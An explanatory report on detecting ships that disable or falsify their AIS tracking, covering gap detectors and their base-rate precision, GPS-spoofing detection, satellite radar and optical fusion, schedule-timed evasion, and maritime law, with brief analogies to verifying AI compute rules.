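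Distance from shore mattered most for longliners. They disabled their tracking most often at or just beyond 200 nautical miles, where most countries' exclusive economic zones end. The coastal state controls fishing inside its zone, so a foreign boat that wants to fish there without permission has a reason to go silent just before it crosses. Fishing boats also gather outside these boundaries lawfully, because the fishing is good there, so Welch and colleagues compared disabling with the amount of fishing. They found more disabling than fishing alone would predict next to the zones of Argentina, Russia and Peru. Disabling was also twice as likely as fishing to occur in or beside zones that two countries both claim.

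Other patterns point to innocent motives. Piracy was the strongest predictor of disabling for tuna purse seiners, which turned off AIS near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea, where pirates had attacked ships. For trawlers, the strongest predictor was chlorophyll, a sign of rich fishing grounds, which suggests that crews were hiding good spots from competitors. The waters off Alaska were one of the four main areas for disabling, but US authorities still follow the trawlers there through a separate government tracking system that competitors can't receive.

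Welch and colleagues could not say which of the events were illegal, since the rules on AIS vary by country, region and vessel size. They traced a few individual cases. The *Oyang 77*, a South Korean boat caught fishing in Argentine waters in 2019, had already disabled its AIS nine times next to Argentina's zone. A single gap beside a boundary could have many causes, but nine by the same boat at the same boundary would be a good reason to send a patrol. The *Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668* had disabled its AIS only twice, on the high seas beyond the zone, before Argentina caught it for the same offence. Both boats are in the study because a coastguard caught them, so these cases don't show how many of the other suspected events hid illegal fishing.

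In a third case, by contrast, both vessels had permission to transfer catch at sea. One crew switched off its boat's AIS but left a second transmitter running on its fishing gear. The gear's signal showed that the boat met a refrigerated cargo ship during the AIS gap, and the boat's flag state confirmed that it had transferred its catch.

### How often is an alarm right?

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, recall is the share of real cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. If a detector had a precision of 0.86 in testing, an investigator can trust 86 of every 100 alarms only if deliberate gaps are as common among the gaps under investigation as they were in the test.

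The article by Welch and colleagues gives no figure for recall, but it can be worked out. They chose their rule by its F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and gives more weight to precision. The formula is:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The rule scored 0.739 with a precision of 0.86, which implies a recall of about 0.47. By this estimate, it missed slightly more than half of the deliberate gaps. The estimate uses rounded figures, and the published score may be an average over several test rounds, but it can't be far off if the score and precision describe the same test. The low recall follows from the choice of score, which favours a detector that makes few false accusations over one that catches everybody.

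About a third of the gaps in the test must have been deliberate, because a detector with a recall of 0.47 and a false-positive rate of 3.72 percent reaches a precision of 0.86 only at that proportion. If deliberate gaps are rarer in practice, a larger share of its alarms will be wrong.

If only 5 percent of gaps are deliberate, then 50 out of 1,000 are, and the detector catches about 24 of them. It also flags 3.72 percent of the 950 innocent gaps, or about 35. An investigator therefore receives about 59 alarms, of which 24, or about 40 percent, are correct. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but a smaller share of its alarms are correct because there are fewer deliberate gaps to catch and more innocent ones to flag by mistake.

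| Share of gaps that are deliberate | Deliberate gaps caught, per 1,000 gaps | Innocent gaps flagged, per 1,000 gaps | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| 5% | 24 | 35 | 40% |
| 15% | 71 | 32 | 69% |
| 33% | 155 | 25 | 86% |

Nobody knows the true share of gaps that are deliberate, and the 5 percent is only an illustration. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) attributed 11 to 16 percent of the fishing activity hidden by gaps in that region to deliberate disabling and the rest to technical causes. If the share of gaps were similar, between 60 and 70 percent of alarms would be right. But the paper's estimate is a share of hours, not gaps, and it comes from the same kind of detector, so it can't serve as an independent check. The filters on distance and reception also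 help by removing many innocent gaps before the detector is applied.

The total count can be roughly right even when most of the individual alarms are wrong. In the 5 percent example, the detector reports 59 deliberate gaps where there are 50, because its 35 false alarms outnumber the 26 cases it misses. The detector is therefore more useful for deciding where to send patrol boats than for deciding which captain to charge, which requires further evidence about the particular ship.

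A verifier of AI rules would have the same problem. If nearly all large computing jobs comply with the rules, a test that wrongly flags just a few percent of them will produce mostly false accusations, even if it did well in trials where half the jobs broke the rules.

### Movements no ship could make

Analysts need a different test for false positions, because the transmitter keeps working and leaves no gap in the data. Raymaker and colleagues looked for GPS spoofing, which gives many ships a wrong position at once. They checked each ship individually, then compared ships with each other.

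The check on each ship uses a Kalman filter, a standard navigation method for estimating where a moving object is from imperfect measurements. The filter predicts where the ship will be at the next report from its latest estimated position and velocity, assuming that it holds its speed and course. This is reasonable over a few minutes because large ships are slow to turn or stop. When the next report arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reported position, then predicts again. If more than seven minutes pass without a report, the filter starts afresh, because its errors would otherwise build up.

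A report counts as anomalous if it fails any of three tests:

- The reported position is more than 5 kilometres from the predicted one.
- The ship's speed is above 60 knots (about 111 kilometres an hour).
- The ship is on land, allowing a margin of 1 kilometre around the water.

For example, a ship at 20 knots covers about 3 kilometres in five minutes. If it then reports a position 12 kilometres from the predicted spot, it fails the first test.

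Raymaker and colleagues deliberately set these limits loosely. Common container ships are built for 19 to 25 knots, and even fast patrol boats reach only 35 to 45, so nothing in ordinary traffic should come near 60. Accidental GPS errors are at most a few hundred metres. In the raw data, 98.5 percent of reports fell within 5 kilometres of the predicted position, but 36 percent of vessels had at least one report that was further off, which shows how often ships' reports go wrong for reasons unrelated to spoofing.

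Raymaker and colleagues recorded an episode only when at least 70 percent of a ship's reports within a 30-minute window were anomalous, so single bad reports didn't count. They closed an episode only after two hours without an anomaly. This left 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, with a median length of 40 minutes. Reported positions on land, the most obvious sign of a false position, made up only 3 percent of the violations.

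### Agreement between ships

An episode on one ship could come from a broken receiver, or from two ships using the same number. The evidence is much stronger if the tracks of several unrelated ships go wrong in the same place at the same time. For each episode, Raymaker and colleagues drew a line from the ship's last good position before the episode to its first good position after it. They marked each point where lines from different ships crossed, then looked for places with at least five such points within 50 kilometres of each other. They chose 50 kilometres because a transmitter on the ground can reach ships roughly 26 to 64 kilometres away, depending on the height of the antennas.

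This produced 31 zones. Raymaker and colleagues judged 13 to be corroborated, meaning that the pattern was distinctive and outside reports supported it. Another 9 had a distinctive pattern but no outside reports to support it, and the last 9 were only suggestive. The claim of strong evidence for at least 22 zones combines the first two groups.

The best example is from the Red Sea. In January 2025 the bulk carrier *Charmous* suddenly appeared to travel in a perfectly straight line out from Port Sudan, and at least 11 other ships nearby showed the same shift at overlapping times. The line's latitude matched, to the fifth decimal place of a degree (about a metre), that of the false track the *MSC Antonia* showed before it ran aground in May. Off Gaza, ships' positions jumped to an airport in Jordan, more often on days of heavy fighting. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in circles for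 days.

The evidence for the other corroborated zones is less direct. For six zones in East Asian seas, it consists of circular tracks and earlier reports of spoofing on the Chinese coast, with no report of the particular events. However, one zone that Raymaker and colleagues called new, off the Russian territory of Kaliningrad on the Baltic, probably deserves a higher grade. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026), a similar study with a public tool, cites independent field measurements of interference there.

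An event in the Gulf of Mexico is more doubtful. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, some of them across thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues treated the simultaneous jumps as strong evidence of spoofing and found the same pattern in public US data, which makes a fault at their data supplier unlikely. But Winkel and colleagues discard jumps that run almost exactly along a line of latitude or longitude, because a transmission or decoding error in one coordinate can cause them. The two teams would therefore disagree on whether to count this event, and it may not be possible to tell which is right from AIS data alone.

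Winkel and colleagues also found that several ships can report the same false position without anyone falsifying the data. Their tool raises an alarm only when the reported positions of at least two ships jump from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, to almost exactly the same spot, typically within 10 metres. Around Amsterdam it still raised alarms in a pattern that seemed to repeat daily. One likely cause is a data fault that sends a ship's reported position back to the port it has just left. When this happens to several ships that left the same port, the tool can raise an alarm.

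Raymaker and colleagues had no confirmed list of spoofing events to test against, so they could not calculate precision or recall. The reviewers who accepted the paper raised this concern. Instead, Raymaker and colleagues ran the first stage of the method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged 89 of roughly 90,600 ships, counted port by port, or about 0.1 percent. If the same rate held for all 367,000 vessels in the data, about 360 of the 2,663 ships with episodes would be false alarms, roughly one in seven. This estimate is rough because the sources of error at sea differ from those in port. Grouping ships into zones afterwards should remove most of these false alarms.

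They also tested whether the zones depended on the settings. Any distance limit from 2 to 10 kilometres gave the same 31 zones. Raising the required share of anomalous reports from 70 to 90 percent left only 17. Zones with few ships were the most likely to disappear, because the method needs enough ships to agree.

Raymaker and colleagues call their results a lower bound on global spoofing. The method does undercount, since it misses shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes, interference that affects fewer than 70 percent of reports, and anything that happens to only one ship. But the results are a lower bound only if the zones it found really are spoofing, which is well supported for the Red Sea and much less so for the nine suggestive zones. AIS data also can't show who sent the false signals or from where.

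*AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) analysed about 966 million messages from 37,460 ships in Korean waters in November and December 2024. It first removed faults in the AIS network. On a third of the ships, old positions had arrived again with new times, so the ship seemed to jump backwards. After that clean-up, 5,242 ships still showed implausible movements. Comparing ships with one another showed that only 134 of them were part of an event that several ships shared. There were 48 such events in the two months.

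The number of suspicious gaps shrank in the same way. Nearly two-thirds of the ships had at least one unusual silence, but only 340 went silent together with neighbours in a way that suggested jamming, which drowns out satellite signals instead of faking them. Park and colleagues ruled out a failure at the receiving station by checking that signals from other ships nearby were still coming through. In one case, five ships south-west of Jeju Island went silent together for 16 minutes while 356 others within about 150 kilometres kept reporting.

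### A ship that lies alone

Analysts can detect GPS spoofing by checking whether nearby ships are also affected, because a false signal from outside reaches every receiver in range. This test misses self-spoofing, in which a crew falsifies its own ship's reports while neighbouring ships continue to report correctly. A method that relies on agreement between ships will exclude the lone ship as faulty. Raymaker and colleagues do this deliberately because they study outside interference. They label such ships "self-spoofed or faulty", a category that includes both oil smugglers and fishing boats with broken antennas.

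Analysts can still identify the likely cause for some of these ships. Raymaker and colleagues compared the identity numbers of the anomalous ships with American, European and British sanctions lists. They found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels, mostly oil tankers, that were probably falsifying their own positions. The low figure counts only ships with sustained episodes, while the high one includes any ship with even one impossible report. One of the tankers, the *Hyperion*, reported circling on dry land near Vladivostok during its voyages to China. Other ships on the same route at the same time had no such problem, which suggests that the *Hyperion* itself was the source.

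Agreement between the ship's neighbours ruled out an outside cause but not a faulty receiver. The sanctions list, which is not part of the tracking data, made deliberate falsification the more likely explanation. In Korean waters, Park and colleagues found a ship that reported positions off its real track on all 47 days when it was sending messages. They attributed this to faulty equipment because no nearby ship was affected. But the data would look much the same if the crew had falsified the ship's position every day.

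Park and colleagues also acknowledge that when one identity number appears in two places at once, AIS data can't show whether two ships share the number or one ship is sending a false position. Their method treats an isolated case as a shared number and discards it. The *Pirop* appeared in two places at once, and the method would have discarded its case if no other tanker had done the same.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and take ships that falsify their positions together for victims of a false signal. Raymaker and colleagues checked for this by counting flags and ship types. The typical zone included ships from 30 flag states and of 5 types, and so many unrelated owners are unlikely to have agreed to falsify their positions in the same way at the same time. The check would be weaker for a small group of tankers under common direction, like the dozen in the Black Sea whose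 positions froze in the same minute.

The *Hyperion* was easy to notice because its false positions were absurd. A careful forgery is much harder to find because the tests use only the ship's own reports, not its real position. The Kalman filter predicts the ship's position at 10:05 from the positions the ship reported up to 10:04, and the test compares that prediction with the position the ship reports at 10:05.

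Suppose one tanker sails up the Persian Gulf to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair at 12 knots, while another stays off the Iranian coast and broadcasts an identical track under its own number. Both tracks keep to the water, stay below 60 knots and match the filter's predictions equally well, so they pass every test with the same score. Changing the limits cannot separate them, because any limit that flags the false track also flags the genuine one. Analysts can still detect a false track if the ship seems to jump between it and the ship's real track, but an invented voyage that begins and ends close to the ship's true position has no such jump.

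The other deceptions at sea can also pass the tests. When two ships meet and exchange identities, each identity number continues from almost the same spot, so neither track shows a jump. A position frozen at sea breaks none of the three limits, and Raymaker and colleagues discard nearly stationary ships before testing. Analysts can add a test for positions that are too still, but it will catch only forgers who make the same mistake as the Black Sea tankers. To learn that the second tanker never left the Iranian coast, analysts need a source that its crew does not control, such as a radar image of the port on the day of the supposed visit.

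## What do satellites and other independent sensors add?

If a crew fakes a voyage to Khor al Zubair, a satellite image of the port won't show its ship there. Radar, cameras and radio receivers on satellites supply most of the independent evidence about ships. None of them records a ship's name, and each fails in different conditions, so analysts usually combine them with each other and with AIS.

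### Radar, cameras and radio receivers

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) satellites send microwave pulses towards the sea and record the echoes. Smooth water reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite, while a steel hull returns much of it, so a ship appears as a bright spot on a dark background. Radar works at night and through cloud.

The main free source is Sentinel-1, a pair of satellites run by the European Space Agency (ESA). Its usual imaging mode covers a strip 250 kilometres wide at a resolution of 5 by 20 metres (Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026, *Sentinel-1 Mission Status*). Each satellite repeats its path every 12 days, so two satellites half a cycle apart can image the same place every six days.

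That interval has only recently become available again. Sentinel-1B failed in December 2021, and some areas then had little or no coverage until April 2025, according to Alaska Satellite Facility's *Sentinel-1 Mission*. ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the date when the replacement satellites, Sentinel-1C and 1D, would begin six-day coverage together. The pair still images most land only every 12 days, keeps the six-day interval for priority areas such as Europe, and doesn't cover most of the open ocean. But neighbouring strips overlap, especially at high latitudes, so some coasts are imaged more often.

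Cameras give more detail than radar but need daylight and clear skies. ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites take optical images at 10-metre resolution and pass over the same place about every five days. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* reports about three times as many vessels in these images as in its earlier radar study, including some shorter than 10 metres. One reason is that radar has trouble detecting wooden and fibreglass boats. Analysts can also estimate a moving boat's speed and direction from its wake.

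Commercial cameras produce sharper and more frequent images. In October 2026 the shipping-data firm Kpler agreed to buy daily imagery from Airbus's SPOT satellites (Schuler, 2026, *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*). The images have a resolution of 1.5 metres and cover a strip 60 kilometres wide. A 180-metre tanker is about 120 pixels long in these images, enough to show its deck layout and colour, compared with nine pixels at Sentinel-1's 20-metre resolution.

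Radio-location satellites pick up a ship's other transmissions, such as its navigation radar or voice radio, and calculate where they came from. Commercial systems return about every three hours, locate a transmitter to within about a kilometre in good conditions, and cover up to 300,000 square kilometres in one pass, roughly the area of Italy. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from the companies' published specifications. The signals can show that two detections came from the same transmitter, but not which ship it is on, and one ship with several transmitters can produce several detections. These satellites cannot detect a ship that transmits nothing.

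| Sensor | What it records | Time between looks, 2026 | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar (Sentinel-1) | Bright spots and a rough length | 6 days in priority areas, 12 over most land | Small or wooden boats, ships close together, open ocean |
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | Outline and wake at 10 metres | About 5 days | Night, cloud, haze |
| Commercial optical (SPOT) | Outline and deck at 1.5 metres | Daily | Night, cloud, anything outside a 60-kilometre strip |
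| Radio location | A transmitter's position to about 1 kilometre | About 3 hours | Ships that transmit nothing |

### From a bright spot to an untracked ship

Source fusion means combining several kinds of data so that each can contradict the others. The largest public example is *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which compared Sentinel-1 images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. The images covered about 15 percent of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place.

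They began by looking for bright spots. A fixed brightness limit would not work, because a rough sea reflects more than a calm one, so the program compared each pixel with a ring of sea around it. It marked the pixel if

brightness > average of the ring + *n* × standard deviation of the ring

where the standard deviation measures how much the sea's brightness varies. Suppose the surrounding sea averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 2. With *n* at 22, one of the values they used, a pixel must exceed 54 to count. They chose *n* separately for each satellite and period so that the program would always find about 60 percent of vessels between 15 and 20 metres long.

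Many bright spots are not ships. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, examined a small radar image around each spot and estimated the object's length and the probability that it was real. Paolo and colleagues trained and tested it on about 12,000 hand-checked examples. It correctly distinguished real objects from noise 97.5 percent of the time. Its typical error in length was 22 metres, which is minor for a tanker but almost the whole length of a small trawler.

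They also removed rocks, sea ice, fixed platforms and less obvious sources of error. For instance, a car moving fast on a coastal road can appear in a radar image more than a kilometre from the road, sometimes in the sea. The filter for fixed objects also removed ships that had been at anchor for a long time.

The hardest step was to decide which spots belonged to ships that were broadcasting. A radar image captures one moment, while the nearest AIS report from a ship may be minutes or hours earlier or later. In a crowded sea, several ships could have reached the same spot. Paolo and colleagues scored every plausible pairing of a spot and a ship:

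score = position probability × chance of detection × agreement in length

The position probability comes from maps of where ships usually go after a given time. The 1,296 maps cover each combination of six vessel classes, six speeds and 36 time intervals, and are based on a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions. The chance of detection depends on the ship's length, how close other ships are, and how likely the ship was to be inside the image. The length comparison uses 2.8 million near-certain matches, which show how often the radar estimate differs from the ship's stated length by a given proportion.

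In this example, a bright spot has an estimated length of 180 metres and two ships are nearby. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic comes from the study.

| | Tanker, 180 metres | Fishing boat, 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Position probability | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Chance of detection | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Agreement in length | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| Score | 0.0057 | 0.000004 |

The fishing boat is more likely to have been at that position, but the tanker scores much higher because its length fits. The program accepts the best pairing, removes that spot and ship, and repeats. If the tanker had not been broadcasting, the fishing boat would have been the only candidate. Its score is below the study's cut-off of 0.0000074, so the spot would have counted as a ship that is "not publicly tracked".

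Paolo and colleagues calculated that the radar should have detected 17 million broadcasting ships, then set that cut-off at the value that produced 17 million matches. This should make the total about right, but individual matches can still be wrong, since a wrong match in one place can cancel a missed match in another.

### What the radar count found

On average, about 63,300 vessels were present in the study area at any moment, and a little under half were fishing vessels. Between 72 and 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 percent of other vessels, mainly transport and energy ships.

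These ranges come largely from an assumption about how common fishing vessels are. Radar can't show whether a vessel is fishing, so another neural network classified each one using its estimated length and its surroundings, such as water depth, distance from port and sea temperature. The network was right 90.5 percent of the time in testing, but its results depend on the share of fishing vessels assumed beforehand, which nobody knows for ships that don't broadcast. Paolo and colleagues therefore calculated the results twice, assuming first that a third of the vessels were fishing and then that two-thirds were.

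The radar detected over 95 percent of ships longer than 50 metres and around 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres. The rate fell steeply below 25 metres. Many industrial fishing boats are only 10 to 20 metres long, so the study must have missed a lot of them. False detections are a smaller problem, at no more than about 2 percent.

AIS alone badly distorts the picture of fishing. The radar count puts 70 percent of fishing vessels in Asia, whereas AIS suggests that Europe and Asia fish about equally. The densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019 was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, with about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres, and no one had mapped it before. Fishing there peaked each May, when China closes its own waters to fishing, and fell by 85 percent when North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic.

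Combining radar with AIS can also help estimate how many ships neither source detects. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) examined 24 radar images of tuna-fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. The images showed 493 vessels, of which 391 matched a ship on AIS and 102 did not. But the radar missed about a quarter of the ships that were broadcasting, and nearly all the missed ships were shorter than 60 metres. If radar detects half the vessels of a certain length, each unmatched detection of that length represents about two vessels. Kroodsma and colleagues made this correction for each length and estimated from 88 unmatched detections in the Indian Ocean that 172 vessels, give or take 30, were not broadcasting.

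### Untracked ships that break no rule

Many of the ships that are "not publicly tracked" aren't hiding. The international AIS requirement exempts fishing vessels, as Kroodsma and colleagues point out, so whether they must use it depends on national law. They knew of no such requirement for Chinese or Seychelles vessels. Taiwan had none when they collected their images, but since January 2022 it has required AIS on fishing vessels over 20 tons. A boat that doesn't broadcast AIS may still be reporting privately to its authorities, like the trawlers off Alaska.

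Most of the untracked transport and energy ships in Asia were in areas where satellites receive AIS poorly, so Paolo and colleagues accept that many of them may have had their transmitters on.

Seventy-five percent of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking data, as were a little under half of all vessels. These figures include ships missing for any reason, not only those that do not broadcast their positions. ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* blurs both points by quoting the mission's manager as saying nobody expected that 75 percent of vessels at sea do not broadcast their positions.

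To show that a silent cargo ship is breaking the rule, a verifier has to know that it is big enough for the rule to apply. The threshold is in gross tonnage, which radar can't measure. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a ship's length, width and type from radar, then uses them to estimate its tonnage. On a small set of 10-metre images, the average error was 14 percent using the ship's true dimensions, but 58 percent using the system's own estimates. With a 58 percent error, the system might estimate a ship of exactly 300 gross tonnage, the threshold for international voyages, at anywhere from about 130 to 470. The same percentage error wouldn't matter for a 100,000-ton tanker, because the estimate would still be far above the threshold.

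### The tanker that had not moved

Independent images are most useful when they contradict a particular report. *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, September 2026) describes the *New Konk*, a tanker that had carried oil to North Korea in breach of United Nations sanctions. In April 2023 it stopped transmitting in the East China Sea, and ten days later its AIS signal placed it off southern China. Satellite images showed that it had never left Sansha Bay, in Fujian province, where it was preparing to deliver more oil.

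The tracking data alone would have been poor evidence. A method that keeps only gaps far from shore would have dropped this one, and a filter that resets after each gap would have accepted the new position as a starting point. The images were conclusive because the crew could not control them.

The crew could partly control what the images showed. The *New Konk* stopped using its own identity numbers in October 2019, and the following year it broadcast the number of another tanker, the *Mouson 328*. UN investigators recognised the *New Konk* from its dimensions and shape in satellite images. Late in 2020 the ship went into a Chinese shipyard with a red deck and came out with a green one and a new name and number. Because owners can repaint their ships, analysts who identify ships by appearance have to rely on features that are expensive to change.

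*We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, reprinted by The News Minute, reports that the *New Konk* broke down in the second half of 2023 and was moored in North Korean waters, and that the researchers lost track of it. In June 2025 a ship in the South China Sea broadcast the *New Konk*'s IMO number, but the researchers think it was almost certainly a different ship.

In a more recent case, the AIS signal of the tanker *Skipper* showed it adrift off Guyana for more than a month in late 2025. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) concludes that the position was probably false from 27 October to 8 December. The New York Times had published an image of the ship at an oil terminal in Venezuela on 18 November.

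In both cases somebody already had reason to look for the ship. Analysts can also search for false positions without a suspect by reversing the usual test, starting from the AIS position and checking whether radar shows a ship there. SkyTruth found the four tankers with false tracks in the Black Sea this way, by looking for ships longer than 80 metres that Sentinel-1 repeatedly failed to detect at their reported positions. If radar misses a ship of that size 5 percent of the time, three misses in a row would happen by chance about once in 8,000 cases, assuming the misses are independent. The test shows only that the position is wrong, so a ship with a faulty receiver or one under GPS spoofing would fail it too.

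### The odds of catching a meeting

A satellite image can contradict a false report only if it was taken at the right time. Suppose two tankers meet at sea for 24 hours in an area that a satellite images every six days. If the meeting is equally likely to start at any moment, the satellite has a 1 in 6 chance of passing over while it is happening.

The chance that the satellite misses all of ten such meetings is (5/6)^10, or about 16 percent, so the chance that it detects at least one is about 84 percent. This result changes quickly with the interval between passes.

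| Time between passes | Chance of imaging one 24-hour meeting | Chance of imaging at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% |
| 5 days | 20% | 89% |
| 6 days | 17% | 84% |
| 12 days | 8% | 58% |

Satellite radar that images an area every six days is a good way to find out whether a fleet habitually transfers oil at sea, but it will miss a particular transfer five times out of six.

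These odds are also an upper limit, because a meeting can appear in a radar image without being detected. Paolo and colleagues found that their detection rate drops when ships are less than a kilometre apart, since a bright ship raises the threshold for detecting others nearby. Two tankers moored side by side may also appear as a single spot. If only half of the imaged meetings were detected, the chance of catching at least one of ten would fall from 84 to 58 percent. Shortening each meeting from 24 to 12 hours would have the same effect. North Korean ships do shorten their meetings, according to a summary of a UN panel's findings by Windward, a tracking firm.

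### When the operator knows the timetable

The calculation assumes that the ships meet at random times, but a crew that knows when the satellite will pass can meet between passes. A 24-hour meeting that begins just after one pass ends five days before the next. The chance of detection is then zero, no matter how many meetings the crew times this way.

The satellites' imaging schedules are public. Sentinel-1's orbit repeats exactly, and the files in ESA's *Acquisition Plans Archive* list its planned images about three weeks at a time. ESA also publishes its plans for Sentinel-2, which cover 10 to 15 days at a time. Publishing the plans helps the scientists and emergency services who use the images, but it also helps anyone who wants to avoid appearing in them. If only half of the ten meetings are timed to fall between passes, the chance of catching at least one drops to 60 percent, and any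 that are caught will come from the half that weren't timed this way.

None of the shipping studies shows that crews time their meetings to avoid satellite passes. The closest evidence is the UN panel's finding, as summarized by Windward, that North Korean ships meet at dusk and dawn, when cameras work badly. Meeting then would not help them avoid Sentinel-1, which passes over around dawn and dusk.

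Better evidence comes from research on air pollution, which has measured what happens when people know the inspection dates. Some American air monitors run only once every six days, on a fixed schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to measure pollution near these monitors on the other days too, and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from a short-term drop in pollution on monitored days, and it was largest when a city was in danger of breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments contributed to the drop.

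A later review by the internal watchdog of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was more cautious. EPA OIG's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on days when monitors that run one day in three were off. The gap was about 4 percent for daily monitors, which have no scheduled days off, so the published schedule can't be the whole explanation. The review found no proof of deliberate evasion at any particular site, but it advised the EPA to stop publishing the schedule and to screen its monitors against other measurements, and the EPA agreed.

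Both remedies would work at sea. A verifier who buys commercial images without announcing when or where restores the 1-in-6 chance of catching a 24-hour meeting, even if the satellite passes no more often. A second sensor on a different schedule forces the crews to avoid both. If that sensor locates radio signals every three hours, a 24-hour meeting cannot fit between passes, so both ships would have to keep all their transmitters silent. An inspector who always visited data centres on known dates would have the same problem as the six-day radar and could solve it the same way.

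### What fusion still takes from AIS

Radar shows a ship as a bright spot, which analysts identify by matching it to an AIS broadcast. If no broadcast matches, the ship stays anonymous. ESA's *Tracking maritime traffic* describes how the agency put AIS antennas on its newest radar satellites to try to narrow the time difference between radar images and AIS broadcasts. So far the satellites have collected AIS data only around Europe and Africa, according to Miranda and colleagues.

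The radar method also depended on AIS. Paolo and colleagues trained the neural network on radar spots that matched AIS with high confidence. They measured detection rates by checking how often the radar found ships with an AIS position less than two minutes from the time of the image. They also used AIS for the table of length errors, the cut-off for matches and the labels for fishing vessels. They found some ships with the wrong length in their AIS data, but too few to do much harm.

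Tuning a radar detector on ships that broadcast their positions is reasonable as long as most ships are honest and the dishonest ones look like them on radar. The second condition is less certain. The detection rate for 20-metre ships that broadcast may not hold for silent ones, which could more often be wooden. A verifier of AI rules who tuned a power sensor on cooperative data centres would be making a similar assumption about uncooperative ones.

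Combining radar with ship broadcasts can also make false identities look true. When two ships swap identities, the radar shows a ship at each broadcast position. Comparing the broadcast length with the radar's estimate should expose a tanker posing as a fishing boat, because the lengths differ so much. It would probably not have exposed the *Giessel*, which swapped with a vessel only slightly smaller, since the radar's error in length is about 22 metres.

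Matching radio signals to AIS is also harder because the signals don't reveal a ship's length. Grimm and colleagues tested this matching on cargo ships along the US coast. Companies don't release their radio data, so the researchers made artificial detections by shifting real AIS positions by about a kilometre on average. When several ships were possible matches, picking the nearest in distance and time was right 90 percent of the time. A more complex statistical model that weighed each ship's whole track was right at most 86 percent of the time. Accuracy would probably be lower with real detections, because the test assumed good conditions and used tracks from ships that were broadcasting continuously.

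Outside interference can also affect satellite radar. Miranda and colleagues report that radio interference once contaminated about 20 percent of Sentinel-1's data and that processing now reduces this to less than 1 percent. The remaining interference includes persistent jamming over particular areas, and it has increased in sensitive ones. Jamming is visible in the image, whereas a false AIS track can look genuine.

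Images also help analysts tell self-spoofing from outside interference, which is partly why Kpler wants them daily. Comparing a ship's AIS reports with its neighbours' helps, but only an image shows where the ship really is. A broken receiver could still explain a false position, though the error is more suspicious if the ship turns up at an Iranian oil terminal.

Analysts can sometimes identify a ship that is not transmitting AIS. On the evening of 25 March 2020, the radio-location company HawkEye 360 picked up voice-radio signals at Syria's Baniyas refinery, where AIS showed no vessels, as Geospatial World's *New Satellite Technology to Track Dark Ships* recounts. The signals suggested that tankers were arriving to unload, but not which ones. The next day, analysts at TankerTrackers identified four Iranian-flagged vessels using 3-metre optical images of the anchorage and their library of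 earlier images.

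## Does exposing a false report stop the ship?

Exposing a false report usually doesn't stop the ship, at least not directly. A satellite image can prove that a tanker was loading in Iran when it claimed to be in Iraq, but this doesn't give a coastguard the right to board it. The possible responses depend on where the ship is, whose flag it flies and whether the flag is genuine.

### Who may act against a ship

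The basic rules are in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which divides authority over a ship among the state that registers it (the flag state), the states whose ports it enters (port states) and the states whose coasts it passes (coastal states).

On the high seas, a ship's flag state, the country that registered it, has nearly all the authority over it. If a tanker falsifies its position in mid-ocean, that country is supposed to respond. RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* explains that the convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, and effective control by the state. But many registries accept ships from any owner, often without checking who the owner is or whether sanctions apply.

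A country can inspect ships that call at its ports and detain unsafe ones. Regional inspection agreements rank flags by their ships' records, and ships under badly ranked flags face bans or more frequent inspections. But an inspector can't reach a tanker that loads in Russia and transfers its oil at sea for delivery to China.

A coastal state has authority over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from shore, but foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through it. The convention lists twelve kinds of activity that end this right, including weapons practice, spying, fishing, and wilful and serious pollution. The list doesn't mention false position reports, though a lawyer might argue that they fall under its last item, which covers any other activity unrelated to passage. The coastal state can also make rules on safe navigation, and a ship that falsifies its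 position there may break them.

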